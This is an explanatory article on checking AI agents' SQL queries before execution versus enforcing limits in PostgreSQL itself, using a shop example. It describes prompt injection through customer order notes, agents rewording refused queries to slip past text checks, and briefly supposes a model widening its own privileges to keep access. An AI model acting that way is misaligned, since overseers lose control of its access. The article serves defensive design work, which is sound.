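# Checking a model's actions by their text and enforcing limits where they run

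## Model-written actions and the two places to check them

An AI agent is a language model that can write text for other software to carry out, such as a database query, a shell command or a request to another program. Such text is an *action*, and whatever it changes or discloses when it runs is its *effect*. People who deploy agents can stop a harmful action at two points. They can put a guard in front of the executing system to judge the text before it runs, or they can configure the executing system to refuse the forbidden effect. Database queries are a good test of the two approaches because the query language has a published grammar, databases have long had their own access controls, and some queries that look like reads change data.

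### A shop, its database and an agent that should only read

Suppose a shop keeps its records in PostgreSQL, an open-source database. One table lists products with their prices and stock, another lists orders, and a third lists customers' names and addresses. Staff ask an agent questions in plain English, such as which mugs are about to run out or whether an order has shipped. The agent writes a query, reads the rows that come back and answers. The shop wants the agent only to read from the database.

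The agent writes its queries in SQL, the standard language for databases of this kind. An SQL *statement* is one complete instruction. `SELECT name, stock FROM products WHERE stock < 10` returns the name and stock level of each product with fewer than 10 units left, and `UPDATE products SET price = 12 WHERE name = 'Blue mug'` sets the blue mug's price to 12. INSERT adds rows and DELETE removes them. The first word of these simple statements shows whether they read or write, but this isn't true of all SQL statements.

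A *transaction* is a group of statements that takes effect entirely or not at all. When the shop records a sale, it adds a row to the orders table and lowers the stock figure, and the first change should not remain if the second fails. COMMIT makes a transaction's changes permanent, and ROLLBACK cancels them. According to the PostgreSQL manual page *Transactions*, the database wraps even a single statement in its own transaction, so every query the agent sends runs inside one.

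Each query also runs under a *role*, which is roughly an account. According to PostgreSQL's *Database Roles*, a role can represent one user or a group, own tables and functions, and grant other roles privileges on what it owns. The shop could give its agent a role that can read products and orders but has no access to customers.

### From the model's output to the rows

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives its prompts and, in some systems, retrieves documents or reasons about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the parameters to pass to it. The environment executes the call. The result goes into the model's context, the text from which it writes its next step, and the loop starts again.

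Many agents send their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools, and the application that hosts the model acts as its client. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a list of tools from the server, the model selects one, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result for the client to pass to the model. *Tools* includes the example of `execute_sql`, a tool that takes a region and a query. The query parameter is a string with no further restriction, so a model can use it to send anything SQL can express.

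For the shop, the MCP server takes the string out of the call, connects to the database under some role and passes the string on. PostgreSQL then processes it in stages, which PostgreSQL's *The Path of a Query* and PostgreSQL's *Backend Flowchart* lay out:

1. A scanner splits the string into tokens, which are roughly its words and symbols.
2. The parser applies the grammar of SQL to the tokens and builds a *parse tree*, a structure that records which parts of the statement belong together. For the query about low stock, the tree has a SELECT at the top, with branches for the two columns, the table and the condition.
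3. A transformation step looks up the names in the database's catalogs and works out which tables, functions and operators they refer to.
4. The rewrite system applies stored rules. If `products` turns out to be a *view*, a stored query that users can treat as a table, this step substitutes the tables underneath it.
5. The planner compares ways of getting the result, for instance scanning the whole table or using an index, and picks the one it estimates to be cheapest.
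6. The executor follows the plan and fetches or changes rows.

The gap between the second and third stages matters a good deal for guards. The parser applies fixed rules about the form of SQL and looks nothing up, so the detailed meaning of the requested operation is not yet available, according to PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage*. A parse tree can show that a query calls something named `stock_report`, but not what that function does when it runs, which depends on the particular database.

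The rows return through the MCP server and the client to the model. If the statement was an UPDATE, the price has changed by then, and nothing the client does with the result will undo it.

### Before it runs and as it runs

A *syntactic check* tests an action's text or grammatical structure before the action runs. It usually relies on either an *allowlist*, which admits only the forms on it, or a *denylist*, which refuses only the forms on it. The shop might admit only SELECT statements on two named tables, or it might refuse INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and a few other commands. The two lists can give the same result on every query the shop has thought of, but the allowlist stops a query nobody anticipated, while the denylist lets it through.

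The check can run in the client, in the MCP server or in a program between them. A member of staff who reads a query before approving it makes the same check. Under the MCP specification, clients should show users a tool's inputs before calling the server and ask them to confirm sensitive operations.

*Execution-layer enforcement* is refusal by the system that carries out the action. In the shop's case, PostgreSQL refuses a command because the agent's role lacks a privilege or because the MCP server has opened a *read-only transaction*, during which the database rejects a defined set of writing commands. A guard in front of the database has to predict a command's effect from its text, but the database doesn't, because it has already resolved the names and is about to do the work. The Model Context Protocol specification requires both kinds of protection: servers must validate all tool inputs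 and implement proper access controls. It does not specify how much to rely on each.

The vocabulary in this field is not settled. Wang and colleagues sort defences into text, model and execution levels, and their execution level includes policies that vet a tool call before it runs. Such a policy is still an advance check, because the executing system plays no part in the decision.

In their simplest form, both kinds of check also judge one action at a time. The version of MCP released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) handles each request independently and keeps no session, so a guard that relies on the agent's earlier actions has to record them itself.

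### What "read-only" can mean

Whoever configures the shop's "read-only" instruction has to choose among at least four meanings of the term, and an agent can satisfy one while breaking another.

| Meaning | An action by the shop's agent that breaks it |
|---|---|
| No changed rows | Lowering the price of a mug |
| No lasting change of any kind | Creating a table, or giving another role access to the orders |
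| No effect outside the database | Making the database server write a file or contact another machine |
| No disclosure of private data | Showing a customer's home address to someone with no business seeing it |

These do not form a simple scale from loose to strict. An agent can write rows without making a lasting change, for example by working out a sales report in a temporary table that the database discards when the session ends. It can also harm the shop without changing anything, by listing every customer's address.

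PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* defines a read-only transaction by the commands it disallows. INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM are disallowed unless they write to a temporary table. All CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands are disallowed, along with GRANT, REVOKE, TRUNCATE and COMMENT. The manual calls this "a high-level notion of read-only" and warns that the database may still write to disk in some cases. The list addresses the first two meanings in the table but doesn't restrict what a query may read. Transactions are read/write by default, so the shop gets these restrictions only if someone turns on read-only mode.

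In MCP, by contrast, a server's developer can attach a label, `readOnlyHint`, to a tool to indicate whether it modifies its environment. A second label indicates whether the tool interacts with outside parties. The project's March blog post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that a server can carry the read-only label and still delete files, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox (operating-system limits on the files and network a process can reach). If the shop's `execute_sql` tool carried the read-only label, the client could use it as a reason to skip the confirmation prompt, but the label would not restrict the query.

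Whoever builds the guard therefore has to define "only read" before asking whether the guard works. For the shop, it should at least mean making no lasting change of any kind, because an agent that grants privileges has done more than read, even if it leaves every row alone. Disclosure needs a separate decision because it depends on who is asking. A dispatch clerk needs an address that a weekend cashier does not, and neither the query's text nor a read-only transaction contains that information.

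### The two errors of a guard

A guard can err by admitting a harmful action or by refusing a harmless one. It can avoid the first error entirely by refusing everything, or the second by admitting everything. A claim that a guard "blocks 99% of attacks" is therefore incomplete without the share of ordinary work that the guard also blocks.

Harmful actions are presumably rare in a shop like this one, so most of the guard's refusals can be mistakes even if it seldom refuses a harmless query. In an invented example, the agent writes 10,000 queries a month, of which 10 are harmful. The guard admits one harmful query in ten and refuses one harmless query in a hundred. Over the month it stops 9 harmful queries, lets 1 through and refuses about 100 that staff needed. More than nine in ten refusals are mistakes, and the staff will soon ask someone to loosen the guard or turn it off.

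Wang and colleagues found this tension when they tested eight defences against planted instructions. None combined strong security and explainability with high usefulness and low delay. The execution-level defences could hold an agent to strict limits, but some cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks. The same trade-off between the two errors applies to a database privilege or a list of permitted statements, but the costs do not transfer directly because many of the defences rely on a second language model as judge.

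An agent can also usually try again after a refusal. Under MCP, a server can report a failed call as an error that the client should pass to the model, so that the model can correct the call. Refusing a harmless query therefore does less damage, because the agent may reword it and succeed a second later. But the agent can also reword a harmful query, and rewording is more likely to get past a check on the query's text than a database that blocks its effect.

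### Where harmful actions come from

The most common cause is a mistake. For example, a manager asks the agent to "clear the cancelled orders" from a summary, and the model writes a DELETE statement that would remove them from the database.

A second cause is an instruction planted in something the agent reads, which researchers call *prompt injection*. The shop's customers can write notes on their orders, and the agent reads those notes. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to models processing trusted instructions and untrusted tool results as a single sequence, even though markers separate them. The model can therefore mistake a customer's note for an instruction from the shop. The Model Context Protocol post repeats the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate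 with the outside. The shop's agent has the first two if its role can read customers' details. Adding an email tool would supply the third, without any change to the database or its guard.

A model might also write a harmful action to pursue an aim nobody gave it. For example, it might widen its own role's privileges to keep access it would otherwise lose.

The database receives the same kind of string in all three cases, and neither type of check needs to establish the cause. But the cause does affect how far to trust a guard's measured error rates. A guard that catches every accidental write in a month of shop queries may still miss a deliberate one, because a mistaken DELETE is not disguised, while an attacker, or a model with its own aims, can search for a form the guard admits. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 14 of the 37 papers on attacks used automated search to find wording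 that works, while researchers still tested defences mainly against handwritten templates.

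## The case for checking an action's text before it runs

A guard can easily block the mistaken DELETE that would remove the shop's cancelled orders. A few lines of code in the MCP server can recognise the statement, refuse the call and return a reason to the model, so the database never receives the query.

### What an advance check offers

The guard checks a query before it runs, so blocking the query leaves nothing to undo. It can also hold a doubtful query for a person to review. In *Cannot execute UPDATE in a read-only transaction*, a user of a JetBrains database editor describes a similar pause. The user tried to run an UPDATE over a read-only PostgreSQL connection, and the editor warned that the statement would modify data. The user went ahead, and PostgreSQL rejected the statement before it changed any data. An early check therefore matters most when the executing system would otherwise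 have carried out the action.

Advance checks take little compute. A program can match a short query against a pattern, or parse it, in far less time than most queries take to run. Such a check doesn't need a second language model as judge, unlike many of the defences that Wang and colleagues tested.

Refusals are also easier to explain, because the guard's author writes the message. It can name the rule and the part of the query that broke it, as in "This tool accepts only SELECT, and your query deletes from orders". The model can use that to write a better query, and staff can see why the original didn't run. Database errors are sometimes less helpful. Winand reported in *Wrong command name in writeable-CTE related error messages* that when PostgreSQL stopped an INSERT inside a larger query, its error named SELECT as the forbidden command.

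The guard can log the query, the person who asked for it and the rule behind the decision, in a form an administrator can read later. A database can log statements too, but if all staff reach it through the agent's single role, its log doesn't show who asked.

The most substantial argument concerns systems whose own permissions do not fit the job. *Allow only SELECT statements in a read-write database* (Galicarnax, 2020) describes a program that needs full write access to its SQLite database but also runs plugins by other developers, which should only read it. SQLite has no user accounts, so the program cannot give the plugins an account with fewer permissions. It could open a second, read-only connection for them, so this case is not conclusive.

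In a forum thread titled *Questionable use of SQL Parsing as a Security Feature for DB access*, the maintainers of the web framework Frappe explain that scripts on a customer's site may legitimately change data through the framework's own functions, so a read-only transaction would break them. The text check applies only to raw SQL, which a script could use to reach other customers' sites on the same system.

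An application may also have finer permissions than its database. Magebit's *magento2-mcp-db-tools* gives agents a tool for querying Magento online shops. The tool links tables to permissions in the shop's admin interface, and the caller's role must hold every permission a query needs. A check like this could let a dispatch clerk read addresses and stop a cashier from doing so, even though both users' queries run under the same database role.

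### Four kinds of check

Syntactic checks range from reading a query's first word to having the database engine analyze the whole query. All of them classify simple queries correctly. If the shop's agent sends `SELECT name, stock FROM products` and then `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'`, any of these checks will identify the first as a read and the second as a write.

| Check | The SELECT | The DELETE |
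|---|---|---|
| First-word test | Admits it, because SELECT is an accepted first word | Refuses it, because DELETE is not |
| Keyword search | Admits it, because it contains no forbidden word | Refuses it on finding DELETE |
| Full parse | Admits it, because the parse tree contains a single SELECT and no function outside the permitted list | Refuses it, because the statement at the top of the tree is a DELETE |
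| Engine analysis | Admits it, because the engine reports only a SELECT and reads of two columns | Refuses it, because the engine reports a deletion from `orders` |

In a **first-word test**, the guard compares the start of the query with a short list. DBHub, an open-source MCP server from the company Bytebase that connects agents to five kinds of database, used such a list in early 2026. For PostgreSQL, it admitted queries that began with SELECT, WITH, EXPLAIN, ANALYZE or SHOW. WITH is the weak entry, because a query that starts with it can then read or write. The keyword introduces a *common table expression* (CTE), a named intermediate result that the rest of the query can use.

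A guard can use a keyword search, which looks through the whole query for words associated with writing to the database. The Python library ractogateway has a guard for model-written SQL with a list of 14 entries, including INSERT, UPDATE, GRANT and REPLACE. A simple keyword search can't distinguish commands from ordinary words. If staff ask which order notes contain "please call", the agent's query will contain the word "call", which is also the SQL command that runs a stored procedure. To avoid such false matches, a guard can remove comments and quoted text before searching.

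In a full parse, the guard builds a parse tree and checks its parts against a list of permitted statements and functions. SqlAugur, an MCP server for Microsoft SQL Server, does this with Microsoft's own parser for T-SQL, SQL Server's dialect of SQL. Each query must be a single SELECT statement, with or without a WITH clause. SqlAugur also rejects some SELECT features, such as an INTO clause that would create a table, functions that fetch data from outside the database, and references to linked servers. The word "delete" in a comment or a customer's note doesn't trigger a rejection, because the parser separates comments and quoted text from commands.

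SqlAugur's developer writes that most MCP database servers use keyword blocking or no validation at all, but gives no count. SqlAugur lets a query read any database on the server that the login can reach, so an owner who wants a narrower limit has to set it in the database, by restricting the login's permissions.

**Engine analysis.** The database engine works out what the statement would do and reports it before running anything. SQLite, which runs as a library inside an application, has the clearest example. The application can register a function called an *authorizer*. According to SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks*, SQLite calls this function at various points while it compiles a statement, and passes it a code for the proposed action along with details such as the table and column. The function returns one of three answers:

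- OK allows the action.
- DENY rejects the whole statement with an error.
- IGNORE disallows the one action and lets SQLite continue compiling the statement.

When an action reads a column, IGNORE makes SQLite return an empty value instead of the column's contents. In *SQLite Database Authorization and Access Control with Python*, Leifer uses this to hide passwords in a table of users, and uses DENY to stop anyone deleting a user. The shop could hide customers' addresses the same way and still let the agent count customers by name.

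But IGNORE does not prevent deletion. If the authorizer returns it for a DELETE, SQLite still deletes the rows, but one at a time instead of by a faster method. SQLite's source code treats any return value other than the three defined ones as a denial, so a faulty authorizer tends to block too much. The authorizer is off by default, and each connection can have only one.

BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, offers a *dry run*, which validates a query without running it. The caller requests one by setting the `dryRun` field. Google Cloud describes the response to a valid query as mostly empty apart from some processing statistics. Google Cloud's Java library can read statistics for a query that include its type, such as SELECT, INSERT or DELETE, and the tables it refers to. A guard can check both against its own list before it sends the query again to run.

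In Google's open-source MCP server for databases, the *bigquery-execute-sql* tool can limit agents to a list of datasets set by the owner. When there is such a list, the tool does a dry run of each query first and rejects any that touches a table outside those datasets. PostgreSQL has a similar command, EXPLAIN, which shows the plan for a statement without running it. But EXPLAIN with the ANALYZE option does run the statement, so a guard that relies on EXPLAIN has to block that option.

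Engine analysis comes closest to execution-layer enforcement, since the engine has matched the query's names to real tables and columns. It still counts as an advance check because no part of the query has run.

### Why allowlists fail more safely

Lists go out of date as databases change. In 2022, PostgreSQL added the MERGE command, which can write rows. A denylist from 2021 that refused only statements beginning with INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE would have let MERGE through as soon as the database was upgraded, and probably nobody would have noticed. An allowlist from 2021 would have refused MERGE because the command wasn't on it.

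An allowlist's mistakes are also easier to find than a denylist's. If the allowlist lacks a harmless form, someone on the staff soon complains that a report has stopped working, and the owner can decide whether to add that form. A missing entry in a denylist produces no complaint, because the query runs.

The same reasoning applies to queries that a guard cannot analyse. The Go package *db* (2026) admits only documented read-only statements and treats any query it cannot parse as a write. When Google's tool restricts datasets, it refuses commands such as CALL because it cannot work out in advance which tables they touch. Magebit's guard refuses access to any table that nobody has linked to a permission. duckdb-mcp, which connects agents to the DuckDB database, has separate switches for different types of statement. The switches for loading code libraries, attaching other databases and changing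 settings stay off even after the owner enables the tool that runs statements.

An allowlist can still be too broad. Allowing SELECT also allows every function that a SELECT can call, and some of those functions change data, so a strict guard lists allowed functions as well as allowed statements.

The tool an allowlist entry names can also change. In February 2026, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, BigQuery's `execute_sql` tool accepted only SELECT statements. By May, `execute_sql` ran any query BigQuery supports, and Google Cloud advised users to prefer a separate tool, `execute_sql_readonly`. An owner who had allowlisted `execute_sql` by name in February would have been allowing writes by May.

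### Why the guard should share the database's parser

A guard's decision is useful only if the guard interprets the query as the database does. SQL dialects differ in their commands, comment syntax and quoting rules. In MySQL, for example, REPLACE can begin a statement that overwrites rows, while in PostgreSQL it is only a function that substitutes text. A guard written for one database can therefore refuse harmless queries on another, or admit harmful ones.

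A general-purpose parser reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Apache Superset, an open-source data exploration program, checks queries with sqlglot, a library that parses many SQL dialects. In May 2026, sha174n proposed a change to Superset because sqlglot could not fully parse some PostgreSQL commands. It returned them as a generic command without the internal structure that Superset's guard needs to check. Like an allowlist, the proposal doesn't assume that unrecognized commands are safe, so it treats these as writes.

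The best choice is the database's own parser, or one from the same maker. For PostgreSQL, the open-source library libpg_query packages the server's parser for use in other programs. The version also matters, because a guard that falls behind its database will fail to parse new kinds of query. SqlAugur used version 170 of Microsoft's parser in February 2026 and version 180 by July. If the shop's guard refused whatever it could not parse, it would block some harmless queries until someone updated it.

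Engine analysis avoids the mismatch because the same program analyses the statement and runs it, but the guard then depends on a feature of one database. For example, the shop could not move an SQLite authorizer to PostgreSQL. A keyword search is easy to move, though it is about equally unreliable on every database.

### The cost in refused work

Bug reports show which harmless queries these guards refuse and what users do about it. MySQL's *Incorrectly identified WITH...SELECT as unsafe for read-only connections* describes a fault in the software that connects Java programs to MySQL. On a read-only connection, this software decided whether to allow a query by its first character, and it refused a WITH query that only read data. The MySQL server itself ran the same query in a read-only session. The report notes that allowing every query that starts with W would not have been safe, because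 WITH can also introduce an update or a delete. The suggested workaround was to send the query over a writable connection, so the false refusal pushed users to give up the read-only protection.

Anki, a flashcard program, has a milder form of the problem. It treats any command that does not start with "select" as a write and clears its undo history as a precaution. In *Using WITH and an sql request breaks undo functionaity*, a user found that the undo button was greyed out after an add-on ran a harmless WITH query during a review.

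Replacing a first-word test with a keyword search causes new false refusals, as an attempt to improve DBHub's check shows. *Fix* (tianzhou, 2026), pull request 292 in DBHub's repository, is a proposed code change meant to catch writes inside queries that begin with WITH. It went through 12 commits, or saved revisions. The first searched the whole statement, except comments and quoted text, for words such as INSERT, DROP and REPLACE.

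Several of the later commits dealt with harmless queries that the new search refused:

1. `REPLACE(name, 'Mug', 'Cup')` only changes text in the result, so tianzhou exempted REPLACE when an opening bracket follows it.
2. MySQL's SHOW CREATE TABLE displays a table's definition but contains the word CREATE. The search now ran only on queries that begin with WITH.
3. A query may use `replace` as a name for an intermediate result. The pattern shrank to REPLACE followed by INTO, and only for databases that have such a statement.
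4. Copilot, an AI code reviewer, pointed out that MySQL does not require the word INTO. tianzhou went back to refusing any REPLACE without a bracket, and accepted that the guard would sometimes refuse a harmless query with something named `replace` in it.

The last step reversed a decision tianzhou had already written into the tests, one of which required the guard to admit such a name in MySQL. With a keyword search, someone has to choose between the two errors for each ambiguous word. The proposal also used an allowlist for the first word but a denylist for what follows WITH, so the second part kept a denylist's weakness. It had 56 passing tests, but they cover cases someone thought of and do not measure how much ordinary work the guard would refuse. tianzhou closed the pull request without merging it on 28 March, the day of the review.

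AWS's MySQL server for agents also had trouble with the word REPLACE. In *(mysql-mcp): (REPLACE() string function blocked as mutating operation in SELECT queries)*, shahar-shabtay-ni reported that the server's read-only mode refused SELECT queries that used REPLACE() to tidy product names or email addresses. The main fix suggested there was to look for REPLACE followed by INTO, the pattern that Copilot's review had found incomplete for DBHub.

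A full parser settles this ambiguity, because a function call and a REPLACE statement appear as different nodes in the parse tree. The remaining problems are mostly about policy. SqlAugur, for instance, rejects stored procedures in ordinary queries, although database administrators need some of them to diagnose faults. Its developer offered selected diagnostic procedures as separate tools and blocked the parameters that would make them write. Administrators can then use those procedures without a looser rule for queries, but somebody has to review each procedure and keep the list up to date.

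*Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, from the documentation of another guard, HeimdaLLM, compares methods on properties including flexibility, which it defines as how well a method handles valid queries that nobody anticipated. A strict allowlist scores poorly on flexibility by design. That is acceptable if the shop's staff ask the same 20 or 30 kinds of question every week, but an analyst who explores the data with a new query each time will be refused far more often.

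Several suppliers of text checks also tell customers not to rely on the checks alone. Atlassian scans queries in its analytics product for forbidden keywords but still recommends connecting with a read-only database user. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), a notice about a flaw in its MySQL server's text check, calls the read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and names the database user's permissions as the effective boundary. By July, Bytebase was describing DBHub's one-click version as both rejecting writes and setting the database session to read-only.

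## The case for enforcing limits where the action runs

A text check has to recognise every way of writing a forbidden request, while a database only has to recognise the forbidden operation. For example, the shop's agent could change the price of the blue mug by sending a plain UPDATE, placing the UPDATE inside a query that begins with WITH, saving the statement under a name and running it by that name, or calling a function that contains it. PostgreSQL reduces all four to the same operation, a modification of `products`, before it changes the row, and it rejects that operation if the agent's role may not modify the table.

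An agent therefore gains nothing by rewording its request after a refusal. This protection also avoids the false refusals that a keyword search causes, because withholding a write privilege from an agent that only reads blocks none of its reads.

The database's limits also apply on every route to the data. If a developer gives the agent a second query tool and forgets to put the guard in front of it, the agent's role still has the same permissions.

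### How PostgreSQL refuses

The easiest limit for the shop to set is a read-only transaction, which blocks INSERT, CREATE, GRANT and the other commands on PostgreSQL's list. PostgreSQL blocks two of the listed commands, EXECUTE (which runs a statement saved earlier) and EXPLAIN ANALYZE, only if the command they would run is also on the list. EXECUTE identifies the saved statement by name, so a text guard would need a record of what the name stands for. An administrator can make a single transaction read-only, or make read-only the default for a session, a role or a whole database.

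Role privileges are more selective. A *privilege* is permission for a role to perform one kind of operation on one object, such as SELECT on `products`. A new role normally has no privileges on existing tables, so the shop can prevent DELETE by not granting it. The shop can also grant SELECT on only some columns of a table, which would let the agent read customers' names but not their addresses.

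Ownership overrides much of this. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the right to modify or destroy an object belongs to its owner, and nobody can grant or revoke that right separately. The MCP server should therefore not log in with the account that created the shop's tables. Functions also need care, because a function normally runs with the privileges of the role that calls it, but its owner can make it run with the owner's instead.

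With *row-level security*, two roles can query the same table and see different rows. Suppose the shop opens a second branch, gives each branch's agent its own role named after the branch, and adds a `branch` column to the orders table. The owner could then write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_branch ON orders
  FOR SELECT USING (branch = current_user);
```

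Here `current_user` is the name of the role running the query. When the north branch's agent counts the orders, PostgreSQL tests this condition on each row and counts only that branch's orders. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database applies the policy before any conditions in the query, except that functions guaranteed not to leak information may run first. If the owner turns on row security but writes no policy, queries by ordinary roles return no rows.

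Row policies can control who sees which rows, which a read-only transaction can't do. The dispatch clerk and the weekend cashier could get different results from the same query, as long as the MCP server connects under a different role for each.

The strictest option is to connect the agent to a *hot standby*, a separate server that answers queries while maintaining a copy of the database by replaying the main server's log of changes. A transaction that changes rows needs an identifying number and has to write to the log. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, transactions on a standby never get such a number and can't write to the log. They can't even write to temporary tables, which ordinary read-only transactions can do.

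A standby also has drawbacks. Its data lags behind the main server's, and it sometimes cancels a query that conflicts with an incoming change. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, frequent updates on the main server will quickly cause the standby to cancel longer queries. A short delay rarely matters when checking which mugs are running low, but a yearly sales report might fail a few times before it finishes.

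### A setting is not a privilege

These limits differ in who can remove them.

| Limit | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| Read-only default | The agent's own session, with one statement |
| Missing privilege | Someone entitled to grant it, such as the table's owner |
| Row policy | The table's owner |
| Standby | An administrator, by promoting it to main server |

The read-only default is the weak one because it is a setting that any PostgreSQL session can override for an individual transaction. In the pgsql-general mailing-list thread *Creating a role with read only privileges*, a user had created a role with this default and expected it to prevent all changes. The reply was that the default might protect against accidents but was "certainly no form of security restriction".

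PostgreSQL's developers chose this deliberately. In *Why READ ONLY transactions?*, Chittenden and Lane disagreed over Chittenden's patch to let an administrator keep ordinary users in read-only mode. Lane replied that read-only transactions were not intended as a security measure and opposed making them one. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a series of posts on PostgreSQL's settings, calls the feature "a guardrail, not a sandbox".

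A guardrail is still useful against a mistaken DELETE, because a model that has misunderstood a request is unlikely to switch off read-only mode first. It offers little protection against a planted instruction or a model with its own aims. Google Cloud's hosted PostgreSQL has a stricter version. According to Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions*, a client can make a session read-only until it ends, and the feature is intended partly for sessions that use MCP tools.

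Promoting a standby to main server also needs planning, because PostgreSQL keeps existing sessions connected and lets them start transactions that write. An agent that could only read on the standby could then change data without reconnecting, unless its role lacks write privileges.

### The configuration AWS recommends

In September, after finding a flaw in the text check of its PostgreSQL server for agents, AWS published advice on database permissions along with the fix. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the boundary "regardless of what SQL reaches it". For a read-only agent, the role should have three privileges and use read-only transactions. In the shop, that comes to five statements:

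```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO shop_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON products, orders TO shop_agent;
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

CONNECT lets the role open a connection to the database. USAGE lets it look up objects in a *schema*, a named group of tables and functions, and SELECT lets it read the two tables. The last statement makes the role's transactions read-only by default.

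AWS also tells users not to connect the agent as a superuser or as the main administrative user. Those accounts bypass row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other people's sessions. If an agent has to write to the database, AWS recommends granting it only the INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE privileges it needs, and only on specific tables.

AWS describes the last part of its read-only advice as forcing read-only transactions at the role level. "Forcing" is too strong if it refers to the default in the fifth statement, since the agent's session can override it. Most of the protection comes from the role's lack of write privileges, but the default helps when a function runs with its owner's privileges. Such a function could change a table that the agent's role cannot, and a read-only transaction would block that write.

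AWS keeps its *blocklist*, a denylist of SQL patterns, alongside the role for defence in depth. If a query gets past the blocklist, the role's privileges still limit what it can do. This is a good reason to restrict the role, but a weaker reason to keep the blocklist once the role is well restricted. One reason to keep it is that a text check can refuse a statement that tries to leave read-only mode, whereas PostgreSQL itself would accept it.

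### Two principles from 1975

The argument for putting limits in the executing system is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists eight design principles for such limits, and two of them apply directly to the shop.

*Complete mediation* requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. A guard in the MCP server cannot meet this requirement alone, because it checks only the requests that pass through that server. The principle also calls for scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. If the owner withdraws the agent's access to `orders`, PostgreSQL refuses the next query, but a guard with its own copy of the permissions may keep admitting queries until someone updates that copy.

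*Least privilege* requires every program and user to work with the fewest privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when nobody suspects the agent of anything. It also makes the cause of a problem easier to find. If prices change overnight and the agent's role can't write to `products`, the owner can look elsewhere for the cause.

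The paper also distinguishes protection from features that only prevent mistakes. Many systems of the time had features that stopped accidental but not deliberate access to other people's data, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that these features provided security. PostgreSQL's read-only default is a feature of this kind, while withholding a privilege is protection in their sense.

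### Why nobody can predict every program's effects

*Rice's theorem*, a result in computability theory that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, gives a more general reason to wait until the action runs. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Whether a program changes a database is such a property, if the database's final contents count as part of the program's output.

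Suppose the shop had a checker that could read any database function and always determine correctly whether running it would change a price. For any calculation that changes no data, someone could write a function that performs the calculation and then lowers the price of the blue mug. The function changes the price only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether each such calculation finishes. This is the *halting problem*, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

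PostgreSQL functions can contain loops and conditions, so the theorem applies to them and rules out a guard that admits every harmless function and refuses every harmful one. A guard can still be safe by refusing every function that nobody has reviewed. A SELECT on an ordinary table that calls no functions is still easy to classify, and most requests from the shop's staff are probably of that kind.

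PostgreSQL can start the function in a read-only transaction and refuse the UPDATE if the function reaches it, so the database doesn't have to predict whether it will. If the calculation never finishes, the price never changes, and a time limit can end the query.

### What a monitor can enforce

Waiting has limits of its own. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a *monitor* can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only halt it. An *execution* is one run of the program, written as a sequence of steps that may be finite or infinite. A *policy* P is a condition on the set of all executions the program could produce. A halting monitor can enforce P only if there is a test p on single executions that meets three conditions:

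1. A set of executions satisfies P exactly when p is true of every execution in the set. "The agent never reads `customers`" passes, because each run can be judged alone. "The agent's answers reveal nothing about customers' addresses" fails, because that depends on how the answers would have differed if the addresses had.
2. If p is false of a finite execution, it stays false however the execution continues. "Every recorded sale has a matching reduction in stock" fails, because the records are wrong after the first statement and right again after the second.
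3. If p is false of an execution, it is already false of some finite beginning of it. "Every order is eventually answered" fails, because after any finite wait the answer could still come.

Policies that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, which informally means they require that some particular bad thing never happens. Access control is one, since any violation ends in an attempt at a forbidden operation, and the monitor can stop the program at that point. But a monitor can't enforce every safety property by halting a program. It can't enforce "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the database", for example, because time continues to pass after the program stops.

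Unlike Schneider's monitor, PostgreSQL can hold both statements of a sale in a transaction and cancel the first if the second fails, so it can enforce a rule about the completed sale at COMMIT. The agent's ability to try again after an error doesn't make more rules enforceable. Schneider showed that giving a monitor the option to notify the program instead of halting it doesn't let it enforce any more policies.

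### A small monitor for the shop

Some safety properties depend on what the program did earlier. Schneider describes these with a *security automaton*, which has states, a starting state and rules for moving between states at each program step. If no rule covers the next step, the monitor stops the program. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending a message after reading a file.

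The shop might want a similar rule that forbids the agent from writing after it reads customer data. This would stop the agent from looking up a customer's address and then copying it into an order note that every cashier can see. The automaton needs two states, *clean* and *exposed*. It starts in *clean*, and each step is one SQL statement.

| Current state | Next statement | New state |
|---|---|---|
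| Clean | Does not read `customers` | Clean |
| Clean | Reads `customers` and writes nothing | Exposed |
| Exposed | Writes nothing | Exposed |

Suppose the agent sends five statements in one conversation:

1. It reads the stock of blue mugs. The state stays *clean*.
2. It updates the price of the blue mug. The state stays *clean*, because the agent has not yet seen customer data.
3. It reads a customer's address. The state becomes *exposed*.
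4. It reads that customer's orders. The state stays *exposed*.
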